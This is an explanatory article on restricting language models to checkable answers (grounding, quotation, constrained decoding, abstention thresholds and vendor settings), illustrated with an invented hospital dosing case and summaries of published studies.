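# Strict modes for language models: trading open-ended answers for answers that can be checked

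## What a strict mode restricts and what it promises

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, try to answer almost any question, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. A strict mode is a setting that limits what the model may answer in exchange for a stated property that someone can check. For example, a hospital could restrict a model to the hospital's own prescribing documents so that a pharmacist can trace every statement in a reply to a page. Settings such as grounding, structured output and selective prediction all make this trade, though researchers and vendors mostly treat them separately.

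A description of a strict mode should name the restriction, the property it promises in return, and who can turn the mode on or off. That person may be the user, who types the questions, or the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model and configures it for users. The promised property is the easiest of the three to misread, because it is almost never truth. A pharmacist can check whether a dose follows from a document, but needs other evidence to check whether the document is medically right.

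### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it, and runs the computation again. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training may teach a model a good deal about the world but rewards plausible text, whether or not it is true.

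Facts in an answer can come from model memory, meaning what the model can state from training alone, or from the context, the text that the model receives with the question. Many products fill the context by retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. Both sources influence the same next-token probabilities, so a number copied from a passage looks exactly like one recalled from memory.

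### The dosing question

In an invented case that illustrates the differences, a hospital has two documents about a drug. The first sets the adult maximum at 4,000 mg a day, and the second halves that maximum for patients with kidney impairment. A pharmacist asks the model for the maximum in kidney impairment. The answer, 2,000 mg a day, appears in neither document, so the model has to combine them. In a variant of the case, the second document is missing.

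Some restrictions limit the sources of an answer, usually to the supplied documents. Others limit its form by requiring the model to quote, cite a source for each claim, or fill in a fixed format that other software can read. A confidence threshold limits when the model answers. Below the threshold, the model abstains, meaning it declines to give a definite answer. If each mode works as intended, the pharmacist gets roughly the following.

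| Setting | Both documents present | Second document missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 2,000 mg, perhaps with advice from model memory mixed in | Some number from model memory, or the general 4,000 mg |
| Supplied documents only | 2,000 mg | A statement that the documents give no maximum for kidney impairment |
| Quotations only | Both sentences word for word, with the halving left to the pharmacist | The 4,000 mg sentence alone |
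| Citation for every claim | 2,000 mg, with pointers to both documents | 4,000 mg as the general adult maximum, with a pointer to the first document |
| Fixed format with one number field | 2000 | A number in any case, unless the format also allows "unknown" |
| Confidence threshold | 2,000 mg, if the model's confidence clears the threshold | No answer, if the gap lowers the confidence enough |

The right-hand column is more worrying because a reply can follow a citation rule or fit a number field and still lead the pharmacist to double the dose.

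### Four properties that come apart

An answer is true if it agrees with the facts. It is grounded if every factual claim in it follows from the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are true. It is correctly cited if each citation points to a passage that supports the claim, and valid in form if it follows the fixed rule for the output. An answer can have any one of these properties and lack another, though people often confuse them.

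In the variant, if the model recalls from training that the dose should be halved, its answer of 2,000 mg is true but ungrounded. If both documents are present, but the manufacturer has since cut the adult maximum to 3,000 mg and nobody has updated the file, the same answer is grounded in the documents but no longer true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating applications built on language models, separates correctness from grounding in the same way. It adds that users of knowledge-heavy applications often care more about being able to verify an answer than about its correctness alone.

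In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test for whether a statement follows from a document. A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave the truth of the source to other measures. Their definition also allows arithmetic across passages, so the halved dose passes. But the limit on inference isn't sharp. One of their examples adds up the running times of three films to get the length of a trilogy, and the reader has to know that those films make up the trilogy because the passages don't mention it. A grading instruction in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for models that judge other models, also allows reasonable inferences across several statements. A hospital that wants no inference would have to ask for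 quotations.

Grounding also does not require completeness. With both documents in the context, the reply "The adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day" is fully grounded but dangerously incomplete. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023) therefore uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to use all the necessary knowledge in the context and add none from outside. Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark addresses a milder version of the problem by disqualifying replies that are grounded but useless, such as saying that a company faced challenges when asked why its revenue fell.

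A grounded answer can still be badly cited, as when the reply is 2,000 mg but cites only the first document. A false claim can also be cited accurately. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a source that matches it, and replaces a growing share of the true claims with the false ones. An existing score that checks claims against their cited sources stayed the same throughout.

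A cited passage may support a claim that the model took from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, which must have come from the model's memory because the passages no longer contained it. In the four models that cited consistently, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. In ordinary use, where the passages and the model's memory agree, such a citation would look correct to a reader.

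Whether an output follows the required format is the easiest property to check and the least informative. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a model whose output met every format requirement for sending an email, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It also describes models that extracted the right price from a receipt but wrote it as text where the format required a number.

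### Coverage and selective error

The promise of a confidence threshold applies to many answers taken together, so nobody can tell from a single reply whether the model's confidence was justified. The terms for this promise come from research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as a predictor, which produces an answer, and a selector, which decides whether to give it, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Coverage (c) is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective error (r) is the share of those answers that are wrong.

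Suppose pharmacists ask 1,000 questions. At one threshold the system answers 800 and gets 40 wrong, so c, the share of questions answered, is 80%, and r, the share of answers that are wrong, is 40/800, or 5%. At a higher threshold it answers 500 and gets 10 wrong, so c is 50% and r is 2%. The stricter setting prevents 30 wrong answers but also withholds 270 right ones. Those 270 are false refusals, questions the system could have answered correctly within its rules. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much worse a wrong dose is than having to phone a colleague. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, calls for more work on fitting abstention to users' needs.

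A strict mode can also withhold answers without reducing the error. *Post-Abstention* (2023) notes that lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error as well. Raising the threshold reduces the error only if the confidence score tends to rank wrong answers below right ones.

### Where a restriction takes effect

The same restriction can be firm or weak depending on whether it is applied through an instruction, the model's training, the decoding step (when a program picks each token), or a check on the finished answer.

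An instruction is a line of text in the context, such as an order to answer "using only the information provided in the context". It shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, often by a lot, but it cannot guarantee compliance because the forbidden tokens remain possible. Jacovi and colleagues put an instruction of this kind into every example in their benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from late 2025 for an updated version, in which the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. Not all of the shortfall is invention, since in the original version a response failed if it missed the point of the request, as well as if it contained even one unsupported claim. Newer models may well do better. A user can also push against the operator's instruction, and McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, measured a mean compliance of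 84.6% in such conflicts across 32 model configurations.

Training changes the model itself so that it follows such instructions more dependably. *HIPO* (2026), which presents one training method, gives one illustrative example in which a model initially ignored an operator's instruction to rely on a supplied list of questions and answers but followed it after training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons why training cannot guarantee that a model will follow instructions. Real use contains more situations than any training process can cover, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

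A restriction can become a guarantee when it is enforced during decoding. In constrained decoding, before each token is chosen, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an output that obeys the rule. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, however likely they were under the model. If the dose field accepts only digits, the word "roughly" cannot appear in it. *ChopChop* (2025) calls such a procedure sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. *OmniStruct* (2025) notes that the output is then valid even if the model has not fully understood the format instruction.

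Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs were valid; with constraints, 100% were valid for all five models. The constraints did not remove all errors of content. One model that had to issue two commands, a web search and an email, issued only the search under every setting, which the format allowed. A strict mode guarantees only that the output follows the rule, and the rule must be one that a program can test on unfinished text. A program can force the dose field to contain a number, but it has no comparable test for whether that number follows from the hospital's documents.

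The last place to enforce a restriction is after generation, when a program or a second model inspects the answer and passes it, rejects it or sends it back. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) distinguishes methods that pick a well-formed output from several candidates from methods that back up to an earlier point and try again when a check fails partway. An exact check, such as searching a document for a quoted sentence, can be as firm as a decoding rule. It stops any misquotation from reaching the pharmacist, though she may get no answer at all.

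Checking whether an answer is grounded requires judgement, so any errors the judge makes become errors in the check. Jacovi and colleagues compared three judge models from 2024 with human labels, trying seven prompts on each. Even with its best prompt, each judge passed between 32% and 56% of the responses it should have rejected. Cheng and colleagues describe the judges in the later version as significantly improved.

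### Who can see and change the setting

Model developers have published rules on who may change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows operators to restrict the model's default behaviour and to stop users from changing it, for instance by fixing the language of the replies. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of developers and users, but leaves most behaviour as defaults that developers and users can override. Microsoft divides control in a similar way in Copilot Chat, where users can choose among sources but can search the web only if an administrator has turned web search on.

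Suppose the model is restricted to the hospital's documents and the pharmacist does not know this. In the variant with the missing file, if the model replies that it found no maximum for kidney impairment, she can't tell whether the drug has no special limit or the hospital's collection has a gap. If she can see the setting, she knows to look elsewhere. Anthropic assumes that users may not see an operator's instructions, and wants the model by default to tell them what it cannot help with, even when it cannot explain why.

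Letting her change the setting is a separate decision. If she can lift the restriction, the hospital can no longer assume that a given answer came from its documents, unless the product records the setting beside each answer. Letting her tighten the restriction does not create this problem. Anthropic makes a related distinction when it asks for more caution towards instructions that unlock behaviour than towards instructions that make the model more conservative.

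A visible switch can still mislead users, because its label does not show where the restriction takes effect. In a support article on Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, Microsoft describes a customer who turned off the model's general knowledge but still found it mixed into the answers. Microsoft's explanation is that the setting "may not be functioning as intended".

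## Answering only from supplied documents

Microsoft's customer wanted answers built only from one collection of documents. Anyone testing for this must first decide what counts as coming from a document, and reasonable definitions give different results for the dosing question.

### A two-part test

To apply its stricter definition of grounding, *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* breaks an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Napoleon is a French general" becomes two facts, that Napoleon is French and that Napoleon is a general. Let C be the facts in the context, N the facts in C that the question requires, and A the facts in the answer. The answer passes if

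N ⊆ A and A ⊆ C,

that is, if it includes everything necessary and adds nothing from outside. Recall is the share of N that the answer includes, and precision is the share of A that the context supports. The paper combines them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With both hospital documents in the context, the reply "The adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day" has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

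Completeness can also be optional. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) defines two tasks in which a model is given a list of claims. In the full task, the model must use every claim and add none, which suits rewriting a text. In the partial task, it may pick the relevant claims, which suits answering from retrieved passages. The partial task is scored on precision alone, so the incomplete reply about 4,000 mg would get full marks.

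### Hard cases for the definition

The definition still applies when a document is false, because it does not depend on truth, but arithmetic is harder to handle. Rashkin and colleagues' test accepts the halved dose of 2,000 mg, but stricter checks may not. The test used by He and colleagues rejects it, because a claim counts as supported only if it means the same as one of the supplied claims. The example instructions in Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* also rule it out, because they require all numbers to appear exactly as they do in the sources. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both approaches. According to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Classic tier lowers a response's score for reasonable inferences, while the Standard tier supports responses that include reasoning. A documents-only mode bought by a hospital could therefore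 block the right dose even when it works as designed.

The mode is useless unless it allows some common knowledge. If the file gives the limit as "4 g" and refers to "renal" impairment, the model must know that 4 g is 4,000 mg and that renal means kidney. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept more than that in *Sufficient Context*. They ask which country Ali lives in, given that Ali lives in Paris and took a train from Paris to Marseille. They count this as enough to answer "France" because no train runs from Paris, Texas, to Marseille. Yet they count the context as insufficient when the model has to infer that a game called Mickey's Safari belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. It is hard to see a principle that separates the two cases. A workable rule for the hospital would allow knowledge of language and units but no outside knowledge of drugs.

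The two-part test can pass a reply that answers only half of a question. Suppose the pharmacist asks for the maximum dose and whether patients can drink alcohol, and the documents cover only the dose. A reply that gives the dose and doesn't mention alcohol passes, because the documents contain no fact about alcohol to leave out. She might then assume that alcohol is safe. The hospital therefore also needs a rule that the model must identify any part of the question it could not answer. An automatic check may flag that statement as ungrounded, because no passage supports a claim about what the whole collection lacks.

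The variant with the missing document is worse. "The adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day" passes both parts of the test because nothing else in the context bears on the question. Even "The maximum in kidney impairment is 4,000 mg a day" is defensible, since the general rule for adults seems to include adults with kidney impairment. Comparing the answer with the documents cannot reveal an exception that is missing from both.

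### Why model memory leaks in

A model given a document often has two candidate answers, one from the document and one from training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times the country had won. It answered "Two", which had been correct until 2022. They also tested models on documents in which the correct answer, a name, had been replaced with a random one. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer to 9.6% of these questions, compared with 23.8% when the documents were unaltered. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, gave the document's answer to 73.0% of the questions with altered documents, which suggests that this kind of training helps a great deal.

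Leakage can also occur when a model adds remembered facts to a correct answer. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included the right answer 81.6% of the time and its chat version 84.8%, but their grounding scores were 26.1 and 55.9. The plain version wrote long replies that mixed facts from the context with facts from memory. Models also grounded their answers better on obscure topics than on popular ones, presumably because they had less to remember. A hospital should therefore expect more leakage on common drugs than on rare ones.

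Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the layers that determine whether a model answers from the supplied context or from what it learned in training. They gave the model false contexts, such as "The capital of France is London", and told it either to use only the context or to ignore it. A question counted as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions, in this case London under the first and Paris under the second. After training the model on this task, they copied internal activity from one run into another to see which layers changed the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, layers 12 to 16 appeared to determine which source the model followed, and later layers, notably layer 24, retrieved the answer.

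The choice turned out to lie largely along one direction in the model's internal state. If h is the state after layer 16, written as a list of numbers, and u is that direction with length 1, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

This replaces whatever h contained along u with a chosen value c. Setting c to 6 steered the model to answer from the context, and setting it to −6 steered it to answer from memory. Setting c without a written instruction gave 83% accuracy on the paired test, against 95% for the same model with the instruction. The same direction also worked in the standard chat version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained on the task. Accuracy there reached 73%, well above what a written instruction achieved. Gemma 2 and Mistral models have similar directions.

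The result suggests that a leak often happens because the model reads the document but answers from memory anyway, which would explain why more or better documents do not prevent it. But the knob worked less well when the model had to use a contextual fact as a step in a calculation, as it must to halve the dose, than when the context contained the final answer. It also only switches the model between two answers, so it does not help with a question that the documents leave open.

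### Instructions, missing tools and training

The easiest way to restrict a model to supplied documents is to instruct it to use only them. Microsoft (2025) advised users of its SharePoint agents to add a rule against using general knowledge, but one user replied that the agent still answered from its own knowledge. He et al. tested how well models follow such instructions. No model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used all the supplied claims and nothing else in more than 30% of its outputs. When models could leave claims out, still at most 70% of a model's outputs were free of unsupported claims. These outputs were long, often built from dozens of claims, and a single error made an output fail, so short factual replies should do better. Newer models probably do better too.

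Removing search and other tools is a firmer restriction, since a program that never runs a web search cannot put a web page in the context. But this blocks only outside sources, and the model can still use what it learned in training. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has separate switches for web search and general knowledge.

Training can make a model rely less on memorized information. If the training documents contradict that information, the model can answer correctly only by using the documents. Minder and colleagues trained models on such documents, mixed with cases in which the model had to ignore the context. The models scored 85% to 95% on the paired test. Llama's gain was smaller on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much smaller on arithmetic.

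He and colleagues used a subtler method that needs no false documents. They took a set of claims and a response written from them, deleted some of the claims, and had the model write a new response from the rest. Each response is the better one for its own set of claims. When the context contains the reduced set, the original response serves as the bad example because it includes claims that the context no longer supports. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way improved from 69.1% to 91.0% in average F1 on the full tasks, and from 73.6% to 93.3% in precision on the partial ones. At 93.3% precision, an answer with twenty claims would still contain more than one unsupported claim on average.

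### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues intervene at the decoding step instead. At each token they run the model twice, once with the documents and once without, and favour the tokens that the documents made more likely. The model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, which a standard function (softmax) turns into a probability. Context-aware decoding replaces the score with

(1 + α) × logit with documents − α × logit without documents,

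where α sets the strength and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the new probability of a token is proportional to

P(with) × [P(with) / P(without)]^α.

Suppose the hospital's file gives a new adult maximum of 3,000 mg, but the model learned 4,000 mg in training. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each number as one token and ignore all other tokens. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

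| Answer | Without the document | With the document | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 mg | 95% | 60% | 30% | 11% |
| 3,000 mg | 5% | 40% | 70% | 89% |

For α = 1, the weight of 3,000 mg is 0.40 × 0.40/0.05 = 3.2 and that of 4,000 mg is 0.60 × 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.38. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 89% and 11%. Ordinary decoding would usually have given the old dose of 4,000 mg, even though the document made the new one eight times as likely.

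On the questions with swapped names, the method with α = 1 raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which was already much better at the task, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original documents, where memory and context agree, FLAN-T5 11B's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 as a generally good setting.

The second run leaves out the documents, so it adds little computation when they are long. A context of 6,000 tokens with 200 tokens of question and answer requires about 3% more computation per step, according to the formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023). The operator needs access to the model's scores for all tokens.

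Context-aware decoding only shifts probabilities, whereas constrained decoding of a number field rules some outputs out. It can do harm in the variant with the missing file. Suppose the model learned the reduced dose in training and, without documents, gives 2,000 mg a probability of 60%, 4,000 mg 20% and a refusal 20%. With the one remaining document in the context, these become 30%, 50% and 20%. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 then moves them to about 9%, 78% and 13%. It favors the document over the model's memory, as intended, and this makes the pharmacist more likely to get double the safe dose.

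### When the passages do not contain the answer

Retrieval often returns passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true, so a program can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. When they used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. They then sorted about 1,450 questions from three public collections by whether the passages were sufficient. In one collection, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

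Supplying passages made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when the passages contain the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of related text may raise a model's confidence. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* also reports that adding related but unnecessary passages lowered grounding scores by 10.7 points on average, more than twice the drop caused by passages that contradicted the model's memory.

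Models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. They count the answers as successes because they study systems that are allowed to use knowledge from training. Most of these answers would break a documents-only rule, so a test that scores only correctness would reward a strict mode for answering from outside the documents.

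How an operator should use a sufficiency judge depends on whether it wants answers from memory. A hospital that has ruled them out can abstain whenever the judge finds the context insufficient, and it loses answers it wanted only when the judge is wrong. Joren and colleagues advise against this rule because it would also discard correct answers from memory. They feed the judgement and the model's own stated confidence into a simple statistical model that predicts wrong answers, and abstain when the predicted risk is too high. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one collection, with about 70% of questions answered, the share of those answers that were right was over 5 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. For a smaller model on another collection, adding the judgement made no improvement. They also trained models to reply "I don't know", but the trained models still gave wrong answers more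 often than they abstained.

Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, so checking it doesn't show whether the model used the passages. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing the names. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages and consistently replaces each with an invented one of the same type. Los Angeles might become "Nova". The model answers the original question and three renamed copies, and the program changes any invented names in the answers back to the originals. The copies should lead to the same answer if the model took it from the passages, but should tend not to if it relied on memory, because it has no memory of Nova. The system gives the original answer only if the answers to at least two of the three copies match it.

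On a set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 abstained 70.1% of the time with Twin Worlds and 5.1% without it. A method based on Joren and colleagues' sufficiency judgements did about as well, at 70.7%, but it also abstained on 49.6% of questions in a collection where most had answers, compared with 0.5% for Twin Worlds. The invented names seem to be essential. When Nguyen and colleagues used the names of well-known real entities instead, reliability fell by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the model had already learned about those entities.

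On 200 hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, compared with 11% for the sufficiency method and 9% for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree. Those two scores were bound to be low, because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions that both methods favoured answering. A fairer comparison is with four other methods that played no part in the selection, which abstained on 18% to 31% of the questions, still far below Twin Worlds. One of the questions was about the position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage said only that Bale had spent much of his career as a winger, and just one of the three renamed copies produced "winger".

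In the variant of the dosing question, this method would help with one of the two likely errors. If the model takes 2,000 mg from its memory of the drug, substituting an invented drug name should remove that number, and the system would abstain. The published version does not look for drug names, so the hospital would have to add them. If instead the model applies the general 4,000 mg to a patient with kidney impairment, all three copies will probably give the same answer and it will go through, because the method detects reliance on memory and this error involves none. Changing the numbers might give a further check, but Nguyen and colleagues leave that to future work. A sufficiency judge could catch the error if it correctly treats a general maximum as insufficient to answer a question about kidney impairment.

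### Switches, sliders and thresholds in products

Microsoft tells Copilot Studio customers to turn off "Use general knowledge" if they want answers grounded only in their own sources. Elsewhere it labels the switch "Allow ungrounded responses", which implies a stronger guarantee, since turning it off would seem to leave only grounded ones. Microsoft doesn't explain in either description how it enforces the setting. When one customer's agent kept mixing in general knowledge, Microsoft suggested confirming that the switch was off, reviewing logs and watching for topics that triggered the problem. This advice suggests that the switch doesn't completely block general knowledge.

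Google and Amazon disclose more, and both check the finished answer. In Google's tool for building conversational agents, the operator picks one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Google Cloud describes the level as confidence that the operator's stored documents support all the information in the response, and the agent withholds any response below the chosen level. A separate filter suppresses content that resembles common hallucinations. Operators can also write their own instructions for composing answers. These should tell the model to return a fixed code when it cannot find an answer, so that the program can react. For the programming interface, Google Cloud describes a threshold from 1 to 5, and relevant snippets from the sources replace any response that scores below it. In the dosing variant, the pharmacist would see the source's sentence about adults and could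 notice that it does not mention kidneys.

Amazon's check scores each response for grounding and for relevance to the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score between 0 and 0.99, and the system blocks responses that fall below either. In AWS's example, a bank's documents list a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. A reply that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge is ungrounded, even though the number is in the source. A check that catches this error might also catch a reply that gives a drug's general dose as the dose for patients with kidney impairment. The check has two tiers, which can score the same response differently, so a threshold of 0.7 may block a response in one tier and allow it in the other. AWS tells operators who change tiers to test their thresholds again on their own data. The default is Classic, the stricter tier.

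Both companies promise only that a response has reached a certain score, not that it is grounded. Automatic judges produce these scores, and they sometimes pass ungrounded responses and reject grounded ones.

A smaller product, docAnalyzer.ai, has a slider that runs from answers bound to the sources to answers that draw freely on general knowledge. Users set a default and can change it for a single chat. Its help page, *Tune how strictly answers stick to sources*, describes the slider as "strong guidance, not enforcement", so even the strictest setting is an instruction that the model may not follow. For high-stakes claims, the page recommends asking for a word-for-word quotation.

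### What the restriction gives up

A documents-only mode withholds correct answers that the model could have given from memory. In the variant, the pharmacist has to look elsewhere even if the model's memory contains the halving rule. How many correct answers are lost depends on how good that memory is. Joren and colleagues' range of 35% to 62% correct on insufficient passages gives a rough idea for models from 2024, though it includes guesses. For a hospital, those odds are a good reason for the restriction. Someone looking for ideas on a subject that their documents barely cover would probably prefer a model that can also answer from memory.

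Losing corrections is more serious, because nothing in the reply shows that one is missing. Even if the model learned in training that the manufacturer has cut the adult maximum to 3,000 mg, the mode requires it to repeat the 4,000 mg in the old file, and better enforcement makes it do so more reliably. Minder and colleagues give a milder example, in which someone asks a model to summarise a newspaper opinion piece and then list criticisms of its argument. The summary should come from the article, but a model restricted to the article could offer little criticism.

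The hospital could recover some of this by letting the model add a separate remark, labelled as coming from outside the documents, whenever its memory conflicts with them. The pharmacist could not trace that remark to a page, but she would know to check the file. An automatic check would have to exempt the remark or flag it without blocking it. AWS offers the option to flag instead of block.

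## Quotation, paraphrase and synthesis

A model that answers only from supplied documents may still reword them, and readers then have to check that the rewording kept the meaning. An operator can reduce this work by making the model quote. Readers can then look for the same words in the documents, but they have to draw any conclusions themselves. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured this trade-off in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, across answers ranging from lists of search results to ordinary chatbot replies.

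### Five kinds of answer

Answers can be sorted by the logical relation between each sentence and the source passages it cites. In the table, s is a sentence in the answer and Q is the set of passages it cites. Q ⇒ s means s follows from Q. Q ⇔ s means each follows from the other, so they carry the same information. Suppose the hospital's documents read "The maximum adult dose is 4,000 mg a day" and "In kidney impairment, halve the maximum adult dose".

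| Kind of answer | Relation | Answer to the dosing question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract | s = Q | The two passages, each with the text around it |
| Quotation | Q ⇔ s, with Q inside s in quotation marks | "The maximum adult dose is 4,000 mg a day", but "in kidney impairment, halve the maximum adult dose" |
| Paraphrase | Q ⇔ s | Adults may take up to 4,000 mg a day, and those with impaired kidneys half as much |
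| Entailed text | Q ⇒ s | The maximum in kidney impairment is 2,000 mg a day |
| Free synthesis | Q ⇒ the cited part of s | The maximum is 2,000 mg a day, and the patient should have regular kidney tests |

The pharmacist still has to halve 4,000 mg herself if she gets the quotation or the paraphrase. A paraphrase can change the words but must not drop information or skip a step of reasoning. The entailed answer gives her the number she asked for. Free synthesis does too, but it is also allowed to add claims without a source, such as the advice about kidney tests.

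A reply that stated both rules and then the 2,000 mg result would also count as a paraphrase under the formula alone, because the result follows from the rules and adds no information. This may be the best reply for her, since it gives her the number and lets her check the arithmetic.

### How the study compared them

Worledge and colleagues first surveyed 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, and analysed the replies of those who had used both search engines and chatbots. The questions covered a medical problem, a tax return, a trivia game and explaining science to a child. These respondents preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for lower-stakes research. They valued search engines for their reliability, variety of sources and clarity about where information came from, and chatbots for their convenience and personalised answers.

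The main experiment compared seven systems, five of which each produced one kind of answer. GPT-4 received relevant passages and wrote an answer from word-for-word quotes. It did this ten times per question, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks, and a quote was 14.5 words long. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer as a paraphrase, as a more concise entailed answer and as a free synthesis with added information. Because all of these started from the same quotes, comparing them mostly isolates the effect of rewording.

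In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google service then looked for supporting passages. The seventh was Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions came from four sets: real Google searches, searches with the added instruction "Explain to a third-grader", questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and consumers' questions about health. Thirty-one crowd workers rated each answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for utility, meaning whether it seemed to answer the question concisely and in a suitable style, but they did not rate whether it was true. They also judged whether each citation supported at least one claim in its sentence, and whether a sentence's citations together supported all of its claims. The researchers timed this last judgement and divided each time by the same worker's average for quoted sentences,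 to allow for differences in reading speed.

### What people gained and lost

Perceived utility was as much as 200% higher for the freest answers than for the most extractive ones, but the share of properly cited sentences was as much as 50% lower, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. These figures overstate the drawbacks of rewording.

The 200% rise in utility probably refers to rescaled ratings, because an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can rise that much only if every extract scores 1 and every free answer scores 3. The ranking is clearer, with extracts lowest, quotation much higher, paraphrase slightly above quotation, and entailed text markedly above paraphrase.

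The fall in properly cited sentences came mostly from the two systems that could add citations after writing. The percentages for the first four kinds below are calculated from the study's counts of failures.

| Kind of answer | Average length in words | Sentences whose citations support every claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed text | 33 | 85% |
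| Free synthesis from the quotes | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 15% |

Entailed text scored about 5 percentage points lower than quotation, which seems a small loss for an answer that is shorter and states its conclusion. Gemini's answers were about as useful and fluent as the entailed ones but far less well cited, so the method of citing mattered more than the amount of rewording.

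Checking times also depend on whether they are measured per sentence or per answer. A paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer to check than a quoted one. The threefold figure is for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, which had about three citations per cited sentence. But entailed answers contain fewer words. When Worledge and colleagues timed whole answers in which every sentence had a citation, entailed and free answers took about as long to check as quoted ones or longer, though these results were noisier. Workers were also told to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check its context. Readers without that assurance would save less time.

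The type of question made a large difference. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts about the films and their directors, and the paraphrase reworded them, but only the entailed answer included the conclusion, "No". Of the quoted answers to such questions that were rated below the top for utility, just over half contained the premises without the conclusion, as a quoted answer to the dosing question would.

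The most common complaint about answers to the health questions was their length. The answer to a question about how often to check blood sugar contained nine quotations, and paraphrasing them would not have shortened it. For the third-grader questions, where the sources used words like "bicameral", utility improved steadily from quotation to paraphrase to entailed text. Still, quotation is often good enough, since between 69% and 81% of the quoted answers sampled in each set got the top rating.

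Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for high-stakes work where the source text is usable as written, such as a lawyer's search of case files. For high-stakes work that needs reasoning or a change of style, such as the dosing question, they recommend paraphrase or entailed text, but admit that no kind of output is yet both highly useful and easy to check.

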